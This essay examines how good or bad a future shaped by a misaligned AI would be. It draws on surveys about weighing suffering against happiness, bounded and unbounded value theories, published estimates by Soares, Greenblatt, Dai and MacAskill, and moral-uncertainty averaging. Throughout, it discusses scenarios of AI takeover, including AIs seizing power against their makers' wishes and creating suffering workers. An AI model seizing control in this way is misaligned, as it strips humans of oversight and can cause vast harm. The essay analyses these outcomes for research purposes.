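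The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether pleasure extends as far above neutral as suffering extends below it. If we are moved mostly by the wish to be rid of bothersome needs, perfect contentment may be the best state possible. Some followers of Epicurus similarly held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. This is hard to reconcile with some people's accounts of their happiest moments. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that either man would have made the trade, but both men seem to be describing more than the absence of pain.

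Shulman gives a good reason not to infer the limits of pleasure and pain in designed minds from the lives of animals. He gives much less reason to think those limits are equal, other than that we don't know which way they would differ. Even if *H* and *D* are equal, the total depends on how much hedonium and dolorium anyone makes. One commenter expected the two to appear together, because rivals could threaten to make dolorium as leverage against anyone who wants hedonium. Shulman asked whether such threats would really be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

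### How many happy people balance an unhappy one?

Psychologists have asked people how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked Americans recruited online to imagine a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the rest were always extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than that it didn't. A second group said what percentage of the time everyone would have to be happy. Among the 474 people included in the analysis, the average answers were about 76% of people and 75% of the time, or roughly three happy people or hours for each unhappy one.

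Participants may have given suffering more moral weight, or they may just have thought torture was more intense than love. A second study, with 356 people, therefore used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), with −1 as the mildest unhappiness and +1 as the mildest happiness. Each participant saw one of four combinations of happiness and unhappiness levels. The last column below gives the share of happy people at which the levels would add up to zero.

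| Level of the happy people | Level of the unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Share at which the levels cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 50% |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 50% |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | 99% |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | 1% |

In the first two rows, participants required more happiness than suffering, especially when both were extreme, though that difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In the third, between four and five barely happy people were enough to make up for one person in the worst agony imaginable, so one unit of happiness balanced about 22 units of suffering. In the fourth, participants wanted 62% of people in perfect bliss to make up for 38% who felt very slightly worse than neutral, so one unit of suffering balanced about 160 units of happiness. No single exchange ratio could produce both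 answers. Participants took some account of intensity, but they seem to have relied mainly on how many people were happy and how many were suffering.

In a third study, Caviola and colleagues tried to isolate moral weight by telling 278 people that the happy and unhappy experiences were mild and equally intense, so that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours together neutral. The average participant still wanted 62% of people to be happy, or 60% of the time, which is about one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, compared with only about 20% of those who compared mild happiness with mild suffering in the previous study. Some of the earlier asymmetry therefore probably came from people imagining that suffering was more intense, and a large minority gave the two equal weight when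 told the intensities were equal.

The asymmetry disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked a different question. They described a world of a million people at 0 and asked 157 participants how much better or worse it would be with one extra person, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant equally good. On average, participants rated adding a person at +100 as 5.06 and adding a person at −100 as 3.08. These ratings are 1.06 and 0.92 from the midpoint, and the difference between those distances was not statistically significant. But a 7-point scale is crude. Someone who thought the miserable person mattered twice as much might still have answered "much worse" for that person and "much better" for the happy one, and their answers would look symmetric.

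An earlier pilot study by Rozin and Royzman produced far higher ratios. They asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. Everybody refused, and nobody would change their mind for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the pleasure went to more people instead of lasting longer, all but one said no number of people would be enough. But pressing the button would have made participants responsible for hurting somebody, and a person can refuse to do that even if they think the outcome would be better.

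Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* takes the 2022 studies to show a "weak asymmetry". That seems fair, since on average people gave suffering between one and about three times the weight of happiness of the same stated intensity. *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* suggests checking whether people would give the same answers if they saw other options or had to think about the consequences of their views. They might not, since their answers already vary a lot with the wording.

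### How far does the scale of feeling extend?

The ratio between extreme suffering and extreme happiness also depends on how intense each can get. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) proposes that valence (how good or bad an experience feels) varies in intensity at least a hundredfold, and that the extremes are common enough to matter. Surveys usually ask people to rate pain or happiness from 0 to 10, which can suggest that the most intense feelings are only about ten times as intense as the mildest.

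They tested this in a 2019 online survey with 97 usable participants, after removing 13 likely bots or joke answers. Each person recalled their most painful and second most painful experiences, rated both from 0 to 10, and said how many times worse the first had been. They did the same for pleasure. The median answer was 2 for both, so half of the participants said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. The averages were higher because a few people gave very large numbers. Among the 77 people with the clearest answers, the averages were 5.6 for pain and 6.0 for pleasure.

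If the worst pain of your life was twice as bad as the second worst, seven steps of that size would multiply intensity by 128. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people recalling 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The simulations fitted the answers better when the experiences were drawn from a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common than from a bell curve.

More than 85% of participants also described a bigger gap than their ratings implied. For example, someone might rate two pains at 10 and 8, which implies that the first was 1.25 times as bad as the second, but say it was three times as bad. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that we use a 0 to 10 scale fairly evenly up to about 8 or 9 and then squeeze everything more intense into the remaining space. They cite an entomologist who created an index of insect stings and equates ten honey bee stings with one harvester ant sting,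 and ten harvester ant stings with one bullet ant sting.

The survey was small and relied on people putting numbers on old memories. About a dozen participants rated their second most intense experience above their most intense one. Others may have used "ten times worse" to mean "much worse". There is also an evolutionary argument against such a wide range. If intense feelings use energy, natural selection should have made them only as strong as they needed to be. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that many separate causes of pain or pleasure can occasionally coincide, so a brain that combines them would need the capacity for feelings far beyond the everyday range.

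None of this suggests that pain weighs more than pleasure, because the survey compared pains with other pains and pleasures with other pleasures, and the typical gap was the same for both. The survey does give us some reason to think that the extremes of both are more intense than ordinary life suggests.

We can learn little from these surveys about how a mind built by a misaligned AI would feel. Caviola and colleagues measured what people think about the value of human happiness and suffering. Their results could help us choose a moral weight if we think people's considered judgements are evidence about value, or if we want our values to resemble other people's, but we can't use them to work out how much pain a computer could feel. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy studied feelings, but only in human brains, which all have much the same design. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if similar brains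 already produce such different experiences, larger and more complex minds might be capable of much greater happiness. Such minds might equally be capable of much greater suffering.

In the comments on his own post, Shulman suggested that we underrate pleasure because we have never felt anything close to the best possible pleasure. He thinks someone who had experienced both extremes would give suffering less extra weight than most of us do. But hardly any of us have felt the worst possible pain either. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, for example, hope that none of their participants had ever been tortured. Experiencing both extremes could make us think better of extreme pleasure, worse of extreme pain, or both.

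### The ratios people use

People who discuss misaligned AI have nevertheless suggested figures. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, Neyman asked others who work on AI alignment whether a misaligned AI's world "rounds to zero". The researcher who guessed that acausal trade might account for half of such a world's value also compared the best and worst uses of computing power. He thought they were "relatively balanced", with the worst perhaps five times as bad per unit of computation as the best is good. Wei Dai gave more credence to a large imbalance, and partly for that reason expected a misaligned AI to be worse than nothing.

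MacAskill reports a provisional estimate from unpublished work that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. He reached it by giving several moral theories some credence instead of relying on one. He says elsewhere that the very worst world is much worse than the very best world is good. Some people would reject any finite ratio for extreme cases. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) sets out an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of wellbeing can make up for it.

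The researcher's 5 already combines how intense the feelings are, how much computation they take and how much they matter. MacAskill's range of 4 to 10 is about the weight of bads against goods. Multiplying the two would probably count the moral weight of suffering twice.

Weighting suffering 5 or 10 times as heavily as happiness makes a moderate difference. Take a future that puts 10% of its resources to the best possible use and 1% to the worst, and leaves the rest lifeless. With equal weights, it is worth 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09. At 5 to 1 it is worth 0.05, and at 10 to 1 it is worth 0. A paperclipper's universe with the same 1% of suffering and nothing good goes from −0.01 to −0.05 or −0.1. We are far less certain about how much suffering a misaligned AI would cause than about how heavily to weight it. If the AI's suffering workers might use anything from a millionth of its resources to 1%,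 that uncertainty alone changes the value of the outcome by a factor of 10,000.

### Does value keep adding up?

These sums assume that value is linear, so that twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good. Linear views put no upper limit on value, and they favor some extreme gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia", a society something like ours but without its worst flaws and with plenty of everything, which never leaves the solar system. They compare a guarantee of this utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. On the linear view, the gamble is far better, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

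One way to avoid this is to say that value is bounded, meaning that it approaches a ceiling as the amount of good increases. But if the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and countless alien civilisations already exist, it would hardly affect our choices. Everything humans could ever do would move the total only a tiny way along the curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough distance, so we would act as if value were linear.

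The ceiling therefore has to apply to the difference our own civilisation makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this has serious problems. Under such a view, one option can rank above another that gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of value. They consider it anyway because this kind of bounded view could make a common-sense utopia nearly as good as anything we could achieve.

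### One ceiling or two?

A bounded view also needs a rule for combining goods and bads. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies the ceiling to the result. Separate aggregation applies one limit to the goods and another to the bads before subtracting.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad with a future that has 5 units of good and none of bad. They don't specify how value changes with the amount of good or bad, so suppose, for illustration, that *x* units of good are worth *x* / (*x* + 1) and *x* units of bad are worth −*x* / (*x* + 1). One unit of good is then worth 0.5, ten are worth 0.91, and no amount is worth more than 1.

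| View | 10 goods and 1 bad | 5 goods and no bads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 − 1 = 9 | 5 |
| Bounded, joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Bounded, separate | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

On the joint view, the single bad cancels one of the ten goods, which lowers the total by only the 0.009 that the tenth good added. On the separate view, the bad is the first of its kind and subtracts 0.5, more than the last five goods add together. The mixed future has a higher value on the joint view than on the separate view whenever the last good adds less than the first bad subtracts.

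The separate view prefers the smaller, purer future here only because the ceiling is so low. With a high enough ceiling, a bounded view gives much the same results as an unbounded one. If it took 100 units to get halfway to the ceiling, for example, the mixed future would score about 0.08 and the pure one 0.05, so the mixed future would rank higher, as it does on the linear view.

With a low ceiling, separate aggregation is extremely sensitive to small amounts of bad. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.5, halfway to the ceiling, and that a star system can be as bad as this utopia is good. Suppose also that a civilisation fills all of the roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, and that all but one of them are good. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. The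 good systems are together worth almost exactly 1 and the bad one is worth −0.5, so the whole future is worth slightly less than a single utopia would be on its own. If bads count ten times as much as goods before the limit applies, the bad system is worth −0.91 and the whole future only 0.09.

The joint view would value this future at almost 1, which seems more reasonable. But it has its own problem when goods and bads are nearly balanced. A future with a million galaxies of torment and exactly enough galaxies of happiness to cancel them out has a total value of 0, which is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the total to 0.5, halfway to perfect, even though the million galaxies of torment remain.

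If a misaligned AI's universe contains suffering and nothing good, the joint and separate views give the same value, since there is nothing to subtract the suffering from. Both differ sharply from the linear view. One bad star system in a universe of paperclips is worth about −10<sup>−22</sup> if value is linear, and −0.5 if it follows the curve above. The claim that a misaligned AI's universe would be worth roughly zero therefore depends on value being linear, or on there being almost no suffering. Even the by-product suffering valued earlier at −0.00000001 equals the suffering in 10<sup>14</sup> star systems of the worst kind, which is enough to bring the universe's value down to the floor of a bounded view, if that view has one.

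### Is there a limit to how bad things can get?

A floor has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose that the total value of bads can never fall below −1, and that a world with 1,000 units of bad and nothing good is worth −0.999. On the separate view, adding 999,000 more units of bad would make this world worse by only 0.001. If adding them also produced one unit of good, worth 0.5, then on this view we should add them.

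The joint view avoids that trade but implies that we should take a reckless gamble. Suppose we start with the same 1,000 units of bad and can toss a coin. Heads adds just enough good to cancel the bad, and tails adds an arbitrarily large amount of bad. The expected value of tossing is at least −0.5, which is better than the −0.999 we get by not tossing.

For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse think any meaningful lower limit is implausible. However bad a future is, it seems that a bigger one, or one with worse suffering, could be twice as bad. But if we keep the upper limit without a lower one, we no longer treat good and bad symmetrically. Suppose the total value of goods still approaches 1, while each bad star system subtracts 0.5. On the separate view, two bad star systems then subtract 1, which no number of good ones can fully offset, and twenty thousand subtract 10,000.

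This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse can illustrate the worst feasible future with a value of −1 on one view and −10,000 on another. On the unbounded view, the best feasible future fills 10<sup>22</sup> star systems with good things and the worst fills as many with bad ones, so the worst is worth −1 if goods and bads weigh equally. A view with both a ceiling and a floor also gives −1 if the two are equally far from zero. With a ceiling and no floor, the best future is still worth 1, but the worst can be worth almost any negative number. The figure of −10,000 is only an example; if each of the 10<sup>22</sup> star systems were bad and subtracted 0.5, the worst future would be worth −5 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

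Two people could therefore value the worst feasible future at −1 and −10,000 while agreeing about how much suffering it contains and how bad that suffering is. Their figures differ because both use the value of the best future as the unit, and they disagree about how good that future would be. If a takeover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to the worst feasible future and otherwise leads to a future with zero value, its expected value is −0.001 for the first person and −10 for the second.

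## What numbers have people given?

Most people who have put a figure on the whole outcome did so in an online essay or comment, often warning that they had barely thought about it. Nate Soares made the most systematic attempt in 2022, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI takeover.

### Seven grades of future

Soares sorted futures into seven grades, many of which his colleague Rob Bensinger devised. The grades apply to our "universe-shard", the part of the universe we could reach before meeting the cosmic horizon or the borders of advanced aliens. The last column gives his rounded probabilities for a world in which humans somehow never build superintelligent AI.

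| Grade | What it means | Probability if humans never build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 3% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling our shard with glorious human civilisations | 15% |
| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 21% |
| Conscious Meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty shard, with a lot of conscious experience | 15% |
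| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 42% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty shard, but not as bad as the last grade | 3% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% |

The zero of this scale lies between Unconscious Meh and Weak Dystopia. Someone who thought a universe of unfeeling machinery was slightly worse than an empty one, perhaps because it had replaced beautiful nebulae, would have to call it a Weak Dystopia. The word "meh" is also misleading. On the total view, a shard full of people slightly less happy than a fairly happy person in 2022 would be enormously better than nothing, but would still count as Conscious Meh.

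Soares considered three other scenarios: humans build a superintelligent AI and align it, humans build a misaligned one, or a random alien species with its own aligned AI takes over our shard. He is highly confident that a misaligned AI would lead to Unconscious Meh, which he describes as a wasteland of "molecular squiggles". He expects random aliens to do much better than a misaligned AI, because evolution would have shaped their goals in a similar way to ours. In every scenario, he gives Strong Dystopia a probability of "~0", meaning more than 0% but less than 0.5%.

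The figures in the table imply a rough upper limit on how often Soares expects a misaligned AI to produce something worse than an empty universe. Without superintelligence, he thinks humans would have a 20% chance of keeping control of the shard, a 50% chance of losing it to aliens, and a 30% chance of losing it to a misaligned AI built by aliens. He gives Weak Dystopia only about a 3% chance overall. So even if misaligned AIs caused all the weak dystopias, only about a tenth of the shards they controlled would be worse than empty. Soares would presumably say much the same about a human-built misaligned AI.

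His confidence depends largely on his view of consciousness. He thinks humans are conscious because of accidents in our evolutionary history, and that an AI could be extremely capable without being conscious. He imagines a time machine to show that something can steer the world without feeling anything. The machine carries out a random series of actions and checks whether the universe has filled with paperclips. If it hasn't, the machine resets time and tries another series. In the one history that isn't erased, probes spread across the galaxy and factories fend off attackers as if a brilliant mind had planned everything, even though the machine hasn't done any thinking.

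This is a good reason to believe that achieving a goal doesn't in principle require consciousness. It is weaker evidence about an AI that somebody could actually build, which couldn't try every possibility and so would have to reason.

Soares gives a 90% probability that, out of hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. The chance that any particular AI is conscious could still be above 1%, because his theory could be wrong, and then a large share of them might be conscious. If half of the AIs were conscious in the remaining 10% of cases, the chance for any one AI would be between 5% and 6%. An unconscious AI could also create conscious workers, so the chance that its universe contains conscious minds should be higher.

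### Readers' predictions

Soares invited readers to enter their own probabilities before looking at his. One reader started but gave up because they didn't know whose idea of value to use. The reply was that everyone should use their own. That is a reasonable way to ask people what they think, but two readers who both answer "Weak Dystopia" may be picturing completely different universes.

Another reader was surprised that Soares and others were so confident, and gave 10% to Conscious Meh, 60% to Unconscious Meh and 30% to Weak Dystopia for a misaligned AI. The reader thought developers often train AIs on objectives that mean something to humans but aren't what humans really value, such as predicting what people will do. An AI that pushed such an objective to the extreme might fill the universe with something like people, living bad lives.

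Someone replied that, among arrangements of matter related to predicting humans, far more are unconscious than conscious. They argued that a working conscious mind is complicated to build, and that an AI wouldn't build one unless its goals specified a great deal about that mind. They added that a paperclipper would also be excellent at predicting humans, so training an AI to make such predictions wouldn't ensure that it wanted anything to do with them. This reply is strong if the AI has to want conscious minds for their own sake, but weaker if they are useful to it as tools.

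### From probabilities to an expected value

These grades rank the outcomes but don't show how far apart they are. To turn the second reader's probabilities into an expected value, we have to choose a value for each grade. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, Conscious Meh is worth 0.01, Unconscious Meh is worth 0, and Weak Dystopia is worth −0.01. The reader didn't mention Strong Dystopia, but suppose they would have written "~0", as Soares did, and that the reader would have meant 0.4%. We can subtract this from the probability of Weak Dystopia so the total is still 100%.

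The worst feasible future could be worth −1 or −10,000, depending on whether badness has a limit, and Strong Dystopia is roughly that future.

| Grade | Probability | Contribution if Strong Dystopia is worth −1 | Contribution if it is worth −10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious Meh | 10% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Unconscious Meh | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Weak Dystopia | 29.6% | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Strong Dystopia | 0.4% | −0.004 | −40 |
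| Total | 100% | −0.006 | −40 |

With the first value, a misaligned AI's universe is worth close to zero. If the reader keeps the same predictions but uses the second value, it is 40 times as bad as the best feasible future is good. The other 99.6% of the probability barely affects this second total.

The probability of Strong Dystopia matters just as much as its value. If it is worth −10,000, its probability must be as low as one in a million for it to contribute only −0.01 to the expected value. In Soares's table, "~0" could mean either 0.4% or one in a million, so anyone who thinks badness has no limit can't calculate even a rough expected value from it.

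One commenter argued that the worst outcomes were negligible because three things would all have to happen: developers align an AI extremely well, they leave it vulnerable to a reversal of its goals, and that reversal occurs. If the chances of these are 5%, 10% and 1%, the combined chance is one in 20,000. But if the outcome is worth −10,000, it still contributes −0.5 to the expected value, a loss equal to half the value of the best feasible future.

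The value of −0.01 for Weak Dystopia was also arbitrary, since the grade covers outcomes from slightly worse than nothing to nearly the worst possible. If Weak Dystopia were worth −0.5 instead, the first total would fall from −0.006 to about −0.15.

### Does it round to zero?

In 2024, Neyman asked alignment researchers whether the value of a misaligned AI's world would "round to zero" or still be substantially positive. Wei Dai's best guess, with great uncertainty, was that such a world would have negative expected value, though Dai didn't say how negative. One reason was that Dai gives some weight to moral views that focus on suffering.

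Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who guessed that half the value might come from acausal trade, thought misaligned AI was probably somewhat worse than a future in which no civilisation from Earth spreads into space, because aliens might use the resources instead. But he thought it was considerably better than a future in which nobody ever makes much use of those resources. Like Anna, he therefore ranked misaligned AI below human extinction but above an empty universe.

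Greenblatt also gave fractions, but his wording is ambiguous. He guessed that if humans controlled the future instead of him, this would lose only about a third of the value by his own lights. He was less keen on AI values, so for AIs it was "more like 1/9 of the value". He must have meant that an AI would keep a ninth of the value, because losing only a ninth would make AI control better than human control.

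The comparison with human control is less clear. If human control loses a third of the value, it keeps two-thirds, and AI control is worth a sixth as much. But Greenblatt may have meant that human control keeps a third, since his numbers go from a third to a ninth. AI control would then be worth a third as much. These fractions also leave out trade. If trade doubles what an AI's universe is worth, the ninth becomes two-ninths, although a human civilisation would presumably gain from trade too. Greenblatt called the numbers "incredibly unconfident".

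Greenblatt's unit is the value of a future that he controls himself, judged by the values he would have after ideal reflection. Someone who agreed with him about what the AI would do could use the same method and get a very different fraction. It would be lower, for example, if they cared less than Greenblatt about whatever the AI wanted.

Others in the thread gave answers without numbers. One expected an AI to become obsessed with something meaningless and fill the universe with it, leaving few minds of any kind. Another thought an unaligned AI could turn out good, bad or neutral, since "misaligned" means only that its goals differ from those its makers intended. They also refused to add suffering and joy together, because they didn't think one could cancel out the other. They expected the future to contain value but couldn't promise it would justify the suffering.

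In a 2023 online exchange, two people argued about how much would be lost if AIs took over. One thought AIs that seized power would achieve about 10–30% as much value as humans would, whereas aliens would achieve 50–90%. The other found this ranking bizarre, because AIs learn from human data and aliens don't. The first replied that the comparison was only with AIs that had seized power, and that the makers of such AIs had probably failed to give them the values they wanted.

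The first person eventually said that the two of them had probably been talking past each other and might disagree only slightly about the numbers, and asked the second for figures. The second person answered that if an aligned AI built tomorrow was worth 100%, an unaligned one built tomorrow was worth 15% and an unaligned one built in 100 years was worth 25%. The 15% was within the first person's range.

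But their percentages didn't measure quite the same thing. The second person valued an aligned AI at only 50% if it arrived in 100 years. When asked why the delay mattered so much, they said they cared more about people alive today and their present communities than about humanity as a species, and much of what they cared about would be gone in a century. That has little to do with how good an AI's use of distant galaxies would be.

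### "Roughly zero" as a convention

MacAskill groups AI takeover with human extinction as roughly zero in value, which is compatible with figures like 15% and one-ninth because he uses a different scale. He measures value relative to the best feasible future, and guesses that the human future will achieve less than 10% of that. If a takeover achieves 10–30% as much as human control, it is worth less than 0.01 to 0.03 on his scale. Someone could therefore accept the 2023 estimates and still agree with him that a takeover rounds to zero.

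A takeover worth 0.03 would be close to worthless compared with the best feasible future, which is worth 1. But MacAskill guesses that the human future is worth at most 0.1, and 0.03 is nearly a third of that, so rounding the takeover's value to zero would matter when comparing it with the human future it replaced.

Some discussions use the paperclipper as the baseline. In a conversation published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris considered how much value would be lost in various futures. Greenblatt said trade might reduce the loss in some of them. But a paperclipper could also trade acausally, so the baseline already includes some of that benefit. We also can't use a scale that starts from the paperclipper to judge whether its universe is better than an empty one.

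### The estimates together

The table also includes two earlier estimates. Barnett argued that a total utilitarian might value an unaligned AI future about as much as a human one, and a LessWrong post estimated the loss of value from displacing aliens.

| Who and when | Compared with | Sign | Size | How considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2022 | An empty universe-shard | Mostly zero or slightly positive | High confidence in Unconscious Meh | Long essay with "off-the-cuff" probabilities |
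| A reader of Soares | An empty universe-shard | 30% chance of negative | No values given | Comment |
| First person in the 2023 exchange | Human control | Positive | 10–30% as much value | Comment, low confidence |
| Second person in the 2023 exchange | An aligned AI built tomorrow | Positive | 15%, or 25% if the unaligned AI comes in 100 years | Comment, little thought about the exact numbers |
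| Barnett, 2024 | A human future, for a total utilitarian | Positive if the human future is good | About as much value | Argued essay without a precise figure |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | A future he controls | Positive against an unused universe, negative against extinction | About one-ninth, before trade | Comment, very low confidence |
| Dai, 2024 | No baseline stated | Negative | Not given | Comment, very uncertain |
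| LessWrong post on displaced aliens | Human extinction | Negative | 0.015 to 0.5 of an aligned civilisation's value | Model with speculative inputs |
| MacAskill, 2025 | Extinction, with the best feasible future as the unit | Either | "Roughly zero" | Working convention in a series of essays |

Averaging the sizes of these estimates would be a mistake because they are in different units. One is 15 per cent of the value of an aligned AI built tomorrow, and another is one-ninth of the value of a future under Greenblatt. The LessWrong post's figures measure only what aliens would otherwise have done with the resources. Anyone who expected the AI to create suffering would have to subtract that too.

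The figures also cover different AIs. Barnett was thinking of AIs that developers had trained to be kind and helpful, whereas the 10–30% applied only to AIs that had seized power against their makers' wishes. Barnett's higher figure may therefore reflect better AIs as much as more generous values. Someone could value unaligned AIs at 50% of the human future on average and still value the ones that seize power at 10%.

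### How much weight the figures can bear

Nearly everyone in the table belongs to a small community that reads the same essays. In both the 2023 exchange and Neyman's thread, somebody recommended Christiano's essay on good successors. The reader who gave Weak Dystopia 30% would have rated it about the same as Unconscious Meh before taking other people's views into account. Agreement is weaker evidence when people adjust their answers towards each other like this. People who choose to answer a question about the value of the universe under AI may also differ from those who don't.

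We can't learn much from votes either. At one point, Neyman's post had an agree/disagree score of about −15, but he couldn't tell whether readers disagreed that researchers had neglected the question, thought his more specific questions weren't useful, or just disliked the post's tone.

One participant in the 2023 exchange said they had spent perhaps one day thinking about how an AI takeover would compare with human control. They guessed that all the people whose judgement they would rely on had together spent less than three years of full-time work on the question. They thought this was remarkably little for such an important question.

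More work could improve parts of these estimates. Researchers might learn more about which AI systems are conscious, or what goals different kinds of training produce. But nobody can check forecasts of the whole outcome the way a weather forecaster can, by counting how often it rained on days given a 30% chance of rain. Human civilisation won't lose control to a misaligned superintelligence hundreds of times, and if it happened once, there might be nobody left to check the forecast. Even with a perfect record of what the AI did, people would disagree about how good or bad the outcome was.

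Greenblatt and Dai disagreed about whether a misaligned AI outcome is better or worse than an empty universe, even after reading each other's reasons. They differed over how bad the worst uses of resources are compared with how good the best ones are, which is partly a moral question. They also expected different things from trade and threats between agents in distant parts of the universe, which nobody has observed.

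## Can different moral theories be put on one scale?

Someone who can't decide which moral theory is right might try averaging them. Suppose Maya gives 50% credence to the total view and 50% to a minimalist view, and is considering a misaligned AI whose workers are mostly happy. The AI's universe is better than an empty one by 1 on the total view and worse by 1 on the minimalist view. The average is 0, so Maya should apparently be indifferent.

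But we could multiply all the total view's values by 10 without changing how it ranks gambles. The average would then be 4.5, and the AI's universe would come out better than an empty one, even though neither theory has changed. Adding a constant to one theory's values wouldn't affect which universe comes out better, because it raises both equally. Before Maya can average the theories, she has to decide how large a unit of value on one is compared with a unit on the other. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

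Economists face the same problem when they compare preferences between people. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Their choices can't show whether the choice matters twice as much to Alice as to Bob, because the unit on each person's preference scale is arbitrary.

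An AI's utility function doesn't share a unit with ours either. A paperclipper that scores each paperclip as 1 would behave the same as one that scores each as a trillion. So anyone who counts the AI's satisfied desires as part of the value of its universe has to decide how much a unit of its utility is worth in ours before comparing what it gains in a takeover with what humans lose.

One way to put two theories on the same scale is to pick a case on which they agree, but the result can depend on which case is picked. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues try this with the total and average views. If the two agree about worlds containing one person, far more is at stake on the total view in a world of billions, so the total view will settle nearly every decision about population size, even for someone who thinks the average view much more likely. If they agree about worlds of 10<sup>100</sup> people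 instead, the average view will settle nearly all of those decisions.

### Three equally credible theories

MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with three theories, each with a one in three chance of being right. One of them, the unbounded view, puts no upper or lower limit on value. The other two put the same upper limit on how good the future can be, but only one of them also limits how bad it can be.

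| | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of the worst feasible future is (−1 − 1 − 10,000) / 3, or −3,334. The ceiling-only view, on which badness has no limit, accounts for more than 99.9% of that. Even if Maya gave this view only a 1% chance of being right, the average would be about −101.

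MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. When they average across the theories, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, the safety-focused option is much better than the upside-focused option, which is far worse than extinction.

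They define a eutopia as a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one, but when they present these options they don't say whether "dystopia" means the worst feasible future. Suppose it does, and that a eutopia is worth the full 1. The values are then:

| | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
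| Upside-focused option | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 | −333 |

These figures fit their description, but a milder dystopia could reverse the result. The upside-focused option is worth 0.7 plus a tenth of the dystopia's average value, so it is better than extinction if that value is above −7, and better than the safety-focused option if that value is above about −1.7.

For a single theory, setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 is only a choice of units. But averaging several theories on this scale assumes that the gap between those two outcomes matters equally on all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this choice "entirely arbitrary" and consider several others.

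### Equal range

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that, in any decision, we should treat the best available action as equally right on every theory, and do the same for the worst. Applied to whole futures, this rule makes the distance between the worst and best feasible futures the same on every theory. That distance is 2 on the unbounded and the ceiling-and-floor views, and 10,001 on the ceiling-only view, so we divide the ceiling-only values by about 5,000. The value of the worst feasible future then changes from −10,000 to about −2 on that view, and the upside-focused option becomes the better one.

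Lockhart's own version depends only on the actions available in a particular decision, so adding a terrible option can change which of the others is best. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is unsure whether animals matter morally. He has three proposals and then receives a fourth, for painful migraine research on rats.

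| | If all animals matter | If only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he thinks the two theories equally likely. With only the first three proposals, both columns have a range of 10, so he can simply add them. Eradicating the disease scores highest, with 24 against 20 for each of the others. Including the rat research raises the range of the animal column to 70, so he has to divide its values by 7 to bring the range back to 10. Cash now scores highest, with 11.4 against 11.1 for eradicating the disease. Including the rat research, which he would never fund, has changed which of the other proposals he should fund.

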